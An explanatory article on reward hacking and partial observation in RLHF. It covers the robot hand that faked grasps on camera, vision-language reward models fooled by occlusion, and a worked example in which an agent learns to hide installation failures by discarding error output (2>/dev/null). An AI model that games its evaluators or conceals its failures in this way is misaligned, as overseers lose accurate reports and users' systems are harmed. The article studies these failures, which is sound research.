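# Reward hacking and partial observation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

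## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and is used when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It became the main method for turning raw language models into chat assistants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's flaws, lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it. The system learns to do whatever its evaluators rate highly, but they can only rate what they observe. If they miss part of its behaviour, training can favour behaviour that looks good to them over behaviour that is actually better.

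That last sentence makes several claims, and some are better supported than others. Separating them requires a few definitions and a little mathematics.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a robot's attempt to pick up a ball or an assistant's handling of one request. Each state has a reward, which is how much that state is worth. The total reward over an episode (later rewards may count for less) is the true return, G. Because the same policy can produce many different episodes, a fair comparison of policies uses their average true return, J.

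In the textbook version the environment hands out the reward. RLHF is for the case where the reward exists only in somebody's head. Having a person score everything the agent does would cost far too much, because agents may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way round this that most later work follows:

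1. The policy acts and produces episodes.
2. A person watches two short clips from those episodes and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the original experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. It gives each step in a clip a number, adds the numbers up, and turns the difference between the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the recorded choices.
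4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more from the reward model. The new policy produces new episodes, and the loop goes on.

People in these experiments typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Their feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with the environment. For the rest, the policy learned from the reward model's extrapolation.

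With language models, whole answers replace video clips. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from the model they started with. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the form of this penalty. It limits how far the policy can optimize against the reward model, but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

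### What a comparison reveals

To get from choices back to values, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here s and s′ are two episodes, and the left-hand side is the probability that the evaluator prefers s. The number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better episode. If β = 1 and the episodes are worth 5 and 3, the difference is 2, and the evaluator picks the better one about 88 times in 100, because σ(2) is about 0.88. A difference of 4 raises that to about 98, and a difference of zero lowers it to 50. Researchers call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. They also allowed a 10 percent chance of a random answer, because people make mistakes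 even on easy pairs, which lowers the 88 to about 84.

The formula can also be inverted. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so an observer who knows β and sees 88 percent can infer a difference of 2. Suppose the evaluator prefers episode A to B 88 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time. Then A's return is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. The returns could be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100, but the best policy is the same either way, because adding a constant to every episode's return raises every policy's average equally. Comparisons therefore determine G up to an additive constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the underlying theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate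 it in *When Your AIs Deceive You* as the starting point for their work on evaluators who see less than the full episode.

The evaluator's error rates carry information about the size of the differences between returns. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order, such as A above B above C. That order is not enough to compare a policy that always produces B with one that produces A or C with equal probability. If the returns are 3, 1 and 0, the second policy is better because it averages 1.5. If they are 3, 2 and 0, it has the same average but is worse, because B now returns 2.

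The guarantee requires unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who sees the whole episode and errs in exactly the assumed pattern. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and that people seldom fit the pattern. Lang and colleagues keep the assumptions about unlimited data and the pattern of errors, and drop only the assumption that the evaluator sees the whole episode. They call the choice model optimistic and expect, though they do not prove, that if RLHF fails with such a well-behaved evaluator, it will do at least as badly with a real one. Because they drop only that assumption, the failures in their results can be attributed to partial observation.

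### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining measured reward while the true return stalls or falls. The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions, a true one and a stand-in or proxy, form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is safe, because no change that raises the proxy total can lower the true total. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable.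 Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but the owner values these options at 1 and 2.

Safe pairs of rewards are rare. Skalse and colleagues show that when policies may randomise freely, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. They admit that this is a strict standard. A pair that fails it leaves a route to worse behaviour, which training may or may not take. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which training with hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Typically, the measured and true rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the measured one keeps climbing.

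Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition closer to practice. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing reference policy, which makes the proxy sensible to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the formal version, in which such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This test is often easier to apply to actual cases because the reference policy provides a baseline.

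The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points were a form of reward shaping, meant to help the agent towards finishing, but that they changed which policy was best.

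Nothing in the lagoon was hidden. The scoring program counted every target hit correctly, and anyone watching could see the boat going in circles. The problem was that the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI suggested human feedback as a remedy and thought a very small amount might have been enough.

In RLHF, too, reward hacking can occur even when evaluators see the whole answer. They may prefer longer answers because longer answers are often better. The reward model then learns to reward length, and the policy learns to pad. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, treat this kind of spurious cue as the core of reward hacking in language models, and count agreement with a user's mistakes as another example.

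### Partial observation

Partial observation means that the evaluator receives only part of the information about what happened. The simplest form is occlusion, where something relevant is hidden behind an object or missing from a log. Information can also be lost when nothing blocks the view. For example, a flat image doesn't show depth, so a simulated robot hand in front of a ball can seem to be holding it.

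Suppose the cleaning robot's owner sees that the attic and bedroom are clean but finds the kitchen door shut, and thinks the kitchen is 70 percent likely to be clean. That probability is the owner's belief, written B. At one point per clean room, the owner values the job at 2.7. This value is the observed return, written G_obs, and its average under a policy is J_obs. The robot gets 2.7 whether it cleaned all three rooms, which is truly worth 3, or skipped the kitchen, which is truly worth 2. If cleaning the kitchen takes any effort, the robot therefore does better by skipping it.

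Lang and colleagues show that when each state always yields the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data maximises J_obs. How misleading this objective is depends on the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator knows the robot's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J even if every door is shut, because the evaluator can work out what the policy achieves on average. Lang and colleagues call this extreme case unrealistic, and it is, but it shows that missing information does not always do harm. It does harm when it leaves the evaluator with mistaken beliefs about things that affect the return.

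A worse policy can be chosen over the best one only if the difference between their evaluation errors is at least as large as the loss in true value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, credit this inequality to Lang and colleagues and define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J, the value it appears to have minus its true value. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 9, an error of −1. A policy worth 6 can come out on top only if it looks worth at least 9, an error of at least +3. The two errors must therefore differ by at least 4, which is the true value lost. The inequality follows by rearranging the condition that the winning policy's J_obs is at least as high as the best policy's. Because the proof doesn't depend on what caused the errors, the inequality holds whether the evaluator's view was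 blocked or the evaluator misjudged what was in plain sight.

Partial observation and an evaluator's inability to judge what they observe need different remedies. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate the difference with an attempted mathematical proof. The evaluator may see every line and still lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct, so showing them more does not help. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction, classing partial observation as tractable within RLHF and people's inability to judge difficult work as a fundamental limit. Their evidence for the latter includes a study by Saunders and others, in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

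Shortage of time is hard to classify as either a failure to see or a failure to judge. Casper and colleagues say that limits on time, attention or care can amount to "effective partial observability", and Li and colleagues include lack of time and capacity in their definition. This is partly right, since evaluators learn nothing from a page they had no time to read. But if every evaluator's mistake counts as partial observation, the term stops explaining anything. *RLHS* (2025), which deals with people who rate advice before they know how it turns out, distinguishes its own subject, the misprediction of later consequences, from what Lang and colleagues study. A workable test is to ask whether the evaluator's verdict would change if they received the missing material. If it would, the problem is what the evaluator could see, and otherwise it is the evaluator's judgment.

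Limits on what the agent can observe cause a different problem from limits on what the evaluator can observe. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the policy has access to the full state and only the evaluator lacks information, so the policy can exploit the gap. If instead the owner can inspect every room but the robot has no sensor in the kitchen, the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty. The remedy in that case is a better sensor, because the reward is correct and the feedback is accurate.

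### Three claims and four questions

With these terms the opening worry comes apart into three claims.

The broadest claim is that training a policy to maximise a measured reward risks reward hacking. This is well supported, and it is not specific to human feedback or hidden information. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern when an AI model judges the outputs and when a program checks the answers. For instance, a checker that looks only at the final result of a calculation gives the same reward to sound reasoning as to a lucky guess with invented steps.

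A narrower claim is that partial observation can make RLHF fail even when the feedback is otherwise ideal. Lang and colleagues prove this mathematically under stated conditions. They show that if the policies that look best to the evaluator are not actually the best, the policy RLHF learns must show deceptive inflation (looking better by making the evaluator overestimate it more), overjustification (giving up real value to avoid being underestimated), or both.

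The third claim, that deployed systems actually fail in this way, is empirical and has the least evidence behind it. Lang and colleagues point out that people give ChatGPT a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages it has read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on such feedback. Conditions that could produce this failure therefore exist in a real product, but ratings alone cannot establish whether they have done so. The four earlier cases that Lang and Forré list are all research set-ups, and in two of them a program stood in for the human evaluator.

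An agent can misbehave for reasons other than its evaluator's limited view. Four questions distinguish the claims, which are easy to confuse.

1. Who evaluated? A person, a language model and a few lines of code go wrong in different ways, and only the first supplies human feedback in the literal sense.
2. What was hidden, and from whom? The answer has to name a particular thing, such as a distance, an error message or a later outcome.
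3. Did measured and true performance come apart? Answering this takes some measure of success that the training did not use. A high score alone is no evidence of hacking, and neither is a bad result that the evaluator also marked as bad.
4. Did the hidden part cause the gap? The cleanest check is to give the evaluator the missing information, change nothing else, and train again. If the misbehaviour goes away, poor visibility was to blame. The boat would have kept circling however many cameras OpenAI had put on the lagoon, because the score already counted every target correctly.

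## Robots judged through a camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) presented the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues to a general audience, mostly through its successes, such as a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements. It also described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping on video. A better view did help in this case, unlike in the case of the circling boat.

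### The hand in front of the ball

A camera maps a point at sideways position x, height y and distance z to the image position (f·x/z, f·y/z), where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling x, y and z together leaves the image position unchanged, so everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot. If the ball is 100 centimetres from the camera and the hand is 80 centimetres away on the same line, the hand covers the ball much as it would when holding it. The main clue is that the hand looks 25 percent larger than it would at the ball's distance. To notice this in a clip of a second or two, an evaluator would have to know how large the hand should look.

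The mistake reached the policy through the reward model. Suppose one clip shows the hand hovering in front of the ball and another shows it off to one side. Neither contains a grasp, so an evaluator who knew the distances would rate them equally. If evaluators instead pick the hovering hand nine times in ten, the choice formula gives a difference in return of ln 9, or about 2.2, ignoring the allowance for random answers. The reward model then learns to score the hovering clip that much higher. A real grasp that looks the same on video gets no higher score. Since hovering is easier than grasping the ball, the policy will probably learn to hover first.

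In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model takes the agent's observations and actions as input, while the evaluators watch video. Even if those observations included the exact positions of hand and ball, the reward model would still have learned the evaluators' mistake, because training fits it only to their choices. Christiano and colleagues collect new comparisons throughout training, because reward models fitted only to early behaviour gave strange results. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons would not correct the mistake about the hand, however, because the new clips have the same ambiguity as the old ones. The method also favours pairs of clips on which several reward predictors disagree, so as the predictors come to agree on a mistake that all the evaluators share,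 it may select fewer clips that involve that mistake.

OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. It reports no other change, so this is good evidence that the missing depth caused the false grasps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, retells the case as an exploited failure of human perception. That is partly fair, since the size of the hand in the image did carry some information about its distance. But the same evaluators apparently judged well enough once they had a reference for depth, which suggests that the problem was more the camera view than their competence.

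The case is still an anecdote. OpenAI did not report the number of runs, the share of misjudged clips or the success rate before or after it added the lines. The main text of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which covers eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, does not mention the episode. The case shows that human evaluators with an incomplete view can train a policy to fake success, but not how often this happens. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", but the case doesn't show an intention to deceive, because a policy can find a highly rewarded position by chance and learn to return to it without any concept of an evaluator.

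Lang and Forré use the same hand to illustrate a remedy that does not change the video. They treat approval as a sum over features of the behaviour, with each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present. Suppose the evaluator fully believes that the hand has grasped the ball, which is a strength of 1, and gives a score of 1. If grasping is the only feature that matters, its value must be 1. In the actual episode the hand has not grasped the ball, so the strength is 0 and the corrected return is 0. The policy now gets the point only if it grasps the ball. This remedy requires knowing what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify such beliefs precisely.

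### A model in place of the evaluator

Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which can score a video against a written instruction, to judge robots. No person gives feedback on the robot's behaviour, so this is not literally RLHF. But the evaluator still depends on a camera, and researchers can use the simulator or an outside measurement to check whether the robot really succeeded, which provides the numbers that the 2017 case lacks.

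The most detailed results come from *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model built to be a robot's only source of reward. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous progress score. It writes a short passage of reasoning about what has changed, then gives a new score between −100 and 100, which is clipped and scaled to produce the reward. Schroeder and colleagues started from an existing model with 8 billion parameters and trained it partly on failures. In simulation, they inserted random actions into expert demonstrations and computed the true progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. For real videos, which lacked these measurements, they played clips backwards and labelled them as lost progress.

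SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm. Each policy began with random actions and never received a demonstration or a true reward. With SOLE-R1 as the evaluator, policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Most of the specialised robot reward models tested scored near zero outside one simulator. The criterion was lenient for all evaluators, because an episode counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment.

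Schroeder and colleagues then compared perceived success, the average of the highest progress score in each episode, with true success by the simulator's measure. They call high perceived and low true success reward hacking. If both are low, the failure is "signal-limited", which means that the reward was too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. The failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were mainly reward hacking, while those with SOLE-R1 were more often signal-limited. The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand, across all the methods, and gave each failure one main cause:

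| Main cause of the error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state ambiguous in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Perceived a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

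The second row gives the share of each model's failures that involved partial observation. SOLE-R1 has the highest share and GPT-5 the lowest, but SOLE-R1 failed on fewer tasks, so the shares alone don't show which model had the most trouble with partial observation. The rows also overlap. Schroeder and colleagues describe the false successes in the fourth row as cases where the images contradicted the verdict, yet their examples are treating occlusion as lifting and treating proximity as a grasp. Occlusion is also a case of partial observation, because the gripper hides the object from the camera. The models differed in how they scored such unclear cases. When the images did not show whether the gripper held an object, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score, which protected it against hacking but withheld credit from near misses that the policy needed to learn from. The general-purpose models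 tended to score unclear attempts as successes, so the policy could earn reward by arranging the scene to look right.

Schroeder and colleagues also retrained SOLE-R1 without the realistic failures, using only successful demonstrations and reversed clips. Reward hacking rose substantially even though the cameras stayed the same, and policies learned to hover near objects, line things up or block the view of a failure. This supports the reading that partial observation gave the policies something to exploit, but the evaluator's training largely determined whether exploiting it earned reward.

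Other vision-language evaluators make the same kind of error. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scoring robots too high and too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had pulled a drawer open. A policy can't exploit an error like the drawer score, which underrates a success.

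Occlusion does not cause all of these failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the one the instruction specified. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials before training to 24.2 percent after.

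Training can make successes and some kinds of failure more common at the same time. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each attempt by e^(r/k), where r is the attempt's score and k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts. Both therefore became more common, while attempts in which the arm achieved little became rarer. Checking only the success rate would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

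Luo and colleagues fixed this by hiding from the evaluator any movement of objects that the instruction had not named. After each simulated attempt, they put those objects back in their starting positions, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. The wrong drawer now appeared never to have moved, so opening it earned little reward. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The problem remained when they rendered the images again without moving anything back.

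### More cameras, and touch

If false successes occur because the camera can't see part of the scene, adding another camera or a touch sensor should reduce them. The best support comes from *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which tested a reward model on 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 83.9 percent correctly with one view and 92.8 percent with several, which cut the error rate by more than half. The paper attributes the gain to having a clear view from another angle when one is blocked. However, the error rate includes other mistakes besides false successes. Fixed recordings are also an easier test than training a policy, because a policy can find and repeat whatever errors remain.

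The reward depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the views. *RMTL* (2026) scores each moment from six cameras and uses the mean, because the gripper may hide the cube from any one of them. The six scores for a single frame differed substantially, and the mean gave a smoother reward over time. But a mean helps only when most cameras have a good view. If a failure looks like a success from only one of the six cameras, and the evaluator scores that view 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.17, which does little harm. If only one camera shows that the gripper is empty, the mean is 0.83, and the policy still gets most of the reward for a fake grasp. In *AnyviewMeter* (2026), averaging an outside camera and a wrist camera improved a model's ranking of progress only slightly, from a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.87.

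Extra camera views help an evaluator only if it can relate the images to one another, and otherwise they can do harm. Schroeder and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini score ten simple tasks using several combinations of images, then trained policies on the scores. The policies truly succeeded most often when the models saw only the outside camera's view. Adding the wrist camera lowered success, probably because the gripper often fills or blocks that view. When both views were combined in one picture, the models sometimes said the scene contained several robots. The main comparison therefore gave GPT-5 and Gemini only the outside view, while SOLE-R1 received both.

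Another option is for the evaluator to report its uncertainty. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) predicts rewards from images, including those from a gripper-mounted camera, and attaches a confidence to each prediction because occlusion makes the predictions worse. A training system could use that confidence to withhold reward when the view is poor, although too much caution can lead to flat rewards, as with SOLE-R1.

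Touch addresses the 2017 problem more directly, because a hand hovering 20 centimetres in front of a ball registers no contact. *TaRL* (2026) learns rewards from recordings of touch during demonstrations. Adding these recordings raised success at picking up a real cube from 37 to 97 percent, and at threading a simulated nut from 34 to 56 percent. Combining touch with visual rewards worked better still. These large gains are in true success, so they could come from rewarding fewer fake successes or from more useful feedback during contact. Separating the two would require counting the failed attempts that the evaluator scored as successes, with and without touch.

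Touch cannot fully replace the camera, because a firm grip on the wrong cup feels much like a firm grip on the right one. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) therefore combines a visual check that the robot has chosen the cup named in the instruction with a tactile check on the force of its grasp. Each check ranked pairs of attempts correctly at least 70 percent of the time, which still leaves many errors that a policy could exploit.

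It also matters whether the policy or the evaluator receives a sensor's readings. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch sensing improved performance most on contact-heavy tasks when the robot had no wrist camera. In that work, the policy received the touch readings. A robot with touch sensors may grasp the ball more reliably, but if its evaluator still watches through one camera, hovering in front of the ball earns as much reward as before.

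## An installer that hides its error messages

Lang and colleagues constructed an example in which we can use simple arithmetic to work out how a failure depends on what evaluators believe about things they can't see. OpenAI's anecdote about the robot hand doesn't give enough information to do this. In the example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer by typing commands. The evaluator who compares its attempts sees only the log, a record of the messages that the commands print, and the agent can keep some of those messages out of the log.

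The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. The CUDA installation may fail, and the ordinary command logs the result either way. If the agent adds `2>/dev/null`, a standard way to discard error messages, the log still records a success but shows nothing after a failure.

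Working drivers are worth 1 point to the evaluator, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. For now, let r = 1.

The difficulty comes from a log that confirms the driver installation but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, or it hid a failed CUDA installation, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure, it values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, whichever happened.

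| What happened after the drivers | What the log contains about CUDA | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with either command | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, ordinary command | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, errors discarded | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that uses the ordinary command averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. An agent that discards error messages truly averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but appears to average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 but appears to be worth −2. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to discard its error messages.

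An evaluator who saw the commands as well as the log would rate hiding at 3 and honest installation at 3.5, so training would favour honesty. The missing information is therefore the only cause of the failure, as Lang and colleagues intended. Hiding errors lowers the agent's true performance by only half a point, because it doesn't make CUDA fail more often. It has a larger effect on the evaluator's rating of the agent, which is wrong by 1.5 points.

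### Why training maximises the observed return

The suspicion is one entry in the evaluator's belief B. For every possible log o, B gives a probability B(s′ | o) to each episode s′ that might lie behind it. If O(s) is the log that episode s produces, the observed return is the true return averaged over these possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all episodes s′.

Lang and colleagues keep the usual choice model but apply it to the observed return, so the evaluator's choices reveal differences in G_obs. Standard RLHF makes no allowance for the log and takes them for differences in the true return. The return function that it learns, G̃, then satisfies

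G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′).

This makes G̃ equal to G_obs plus a constant, so the policy with the highest average G̃ also has the highest J_obs. In the installer example with β = 1, the evaluator prefers the silent log to the logged failure about 88% of the time. The reward model therefore learns that a hidden failure is 2 points better than a logged one, when it is actually 1 point worse. Lang and Forré later described standard RLHF as using the wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs and hoping it works anyway.

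Dropping the reward model does not help, because the mistake is already in the evaluator's choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to RLHF that adjusts the policy directly to fit the recorded choices. Lang and colleagues extend their argument to it through a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh about inverse preference learning, a broader method that includes DPO. That method converges on the policy that maximises whichever implicit reward best matches the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator chose between logs, the implicit return is again G_obs.

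### Too little suspicion and too much

A more suspicious evaluator would rate the silent log lower. To find how much suspicion it takes to make honesty pay, only failures matter, because the two commands earn the same when CUDA installs. An open failure has an observed return of −4. With suspicion q, the silent log has an observed return of

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−4 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r).

The agent gains by hiding errors as long as this is more than −4, which means q < 5/(5 + r). For r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent, so an evaluator who thinks that four out of five silent logs conceal a failure still trains the agent to conceal failures. The threshold is this high because the evaluator much prefers an agent that simply stopped to one that failed, and even a small chance that it stopped makes a silent log look better than an error message. The threshold falls if the evaluator minds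 hidden failures more, and is one half at r = 5. At r = 0 the agent gains by hiding errors unless the evaluator is certain that a silent log conceals a failure, although hiding does no harm in that case.

Above the threshold RLHF learns the honest policy, provided that CUDA was worth attempting. An attempt adds 10 points with probability p and takes away 5 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if p is above one third. When p is lower, the agent should install the drivers and stop. Here are the values for p = 0.1, again with r = 1:

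| Policy | True average | Observed average at suspicion 0.5 | Observed average at suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with the ordinary command | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

The agent learns to hide its failures from the less suspicious evaluator and to fail openly with the more suspicious one. No level of suspicion would teach it to stop, because discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping. When CUDA fails, discarding errors leaves the same silent log as stopping, and when CUDA installs, it shows a success. So an unsuspicious evaluator can lose 4.4 points per episode here, far more than the half point in the earlier case.

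At a suspicion of 0.9, the agent hides nothing, but the result is still bad. The evaluator scores stopping 5.4 points too low because it takes a silent log as almost certain evidence of a concealed failure. The agent avoids this low score by attempting an installation that fails nine times in ten, with the error visible. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, after the psychological finding that people can come to depend on outside rewards to keep working at a task.

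In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview, the co-author Scott Emmons illustrates overjustification with a child cleaning the house who always carries the broom through the living room so that his parents can see him working. The detour wastes time and disturbs their television. Emmons sees overjustification as a conflict between getting the task done and keeping people informed, not as a new danger, and agrees with his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that it is partly a tax on caution. That seems right for the broom, but in the installer example the loss is 3.5 points when the maximum possible score is 1, and the user's system is damaged.

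A variant of the example replaces CUDA with NumPy, a Python library. By default, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds and an error when it fails. The `--verbose` option makes a successful installation print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. An empty log now means that either NumPy installed quietly or the agent never tried to install it. The evaluator's trust, meaning the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet success, is what matters here.

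Installing NumPy earns 5 points, while a failure and the long report each subtract 1. With an even chance of success, the default installation adds 2 points on average, the verbose one adds 1.5 and skipping NumPy adds nothing. At a trust of 0.9, however, skipping appears to add 4.5 points, so RLHF teaches the agent to skip the installation. At a trust of 0.1, skipping appears to add only 0.5 points, so the agent learns to use the verbose option. The agent's choice changes at a trust of 0.3, where skipping and verbose installation both appear to add 1.5 points.

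The agent never learns the best policy, which is the default installation. Skipping NumPy always gets the rating for a silent log, while the default installation gets that rating only when it succeeds and a lower one when it logs an error. Judging better how far to trust a silent log can't fix this. In the CUDA example, enough suspicion of silent logs did produce the right policy when the installation was worth attempting.

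### The theorem

The central theorem of the paper, which Lang and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, covers every case in which RLHF learns the wrong policy because of what the evaluator could not see. It uses two kinds of error. For a single episode, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages under policy π. Two definitions follow, each of which compares a policy π with a reference policy:

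- π shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is higher too.
- π shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ is lower than the reference policy's and its J is lower too.

Now assume that a given state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

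The proof starts from single episodes. If the evaluator overestimates an episode by 3, then E⁺ is 3, E⁻ is 0 and G_obs − G is 3. If the evaluator underestimates it by 3, then E⁺ is 0, E⁻ is 3 and G_obs − G is −3. In every case G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over the episodes of a policy gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

By assumption, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*. The left-hand side is therefore larger for π_obs, and so is the right-hand side. This requires a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both. If Ē⁺ is higher, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

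For the agent that hid its errors, J_obs − J is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, all of it overestimation. The agent that attempted a hopeless installation has zero overestimation error and zero underestimation error, but an agent that stopped instead would have had an underestimation error of 5.4.

The theorem requires π* to look strictly worse than π_obs. A restatement in the paper's appendix omits this condition, and without it the result can fail. For example, at a suspicion of exactly 5/6 and an even chance of success, hiding errors and logging them both have a J_obs of 3.5. Hiding is truly worse but doesn't look better, so it is not deceptive inflation. It is not overjustification either, because neither policy has any underestimation error.

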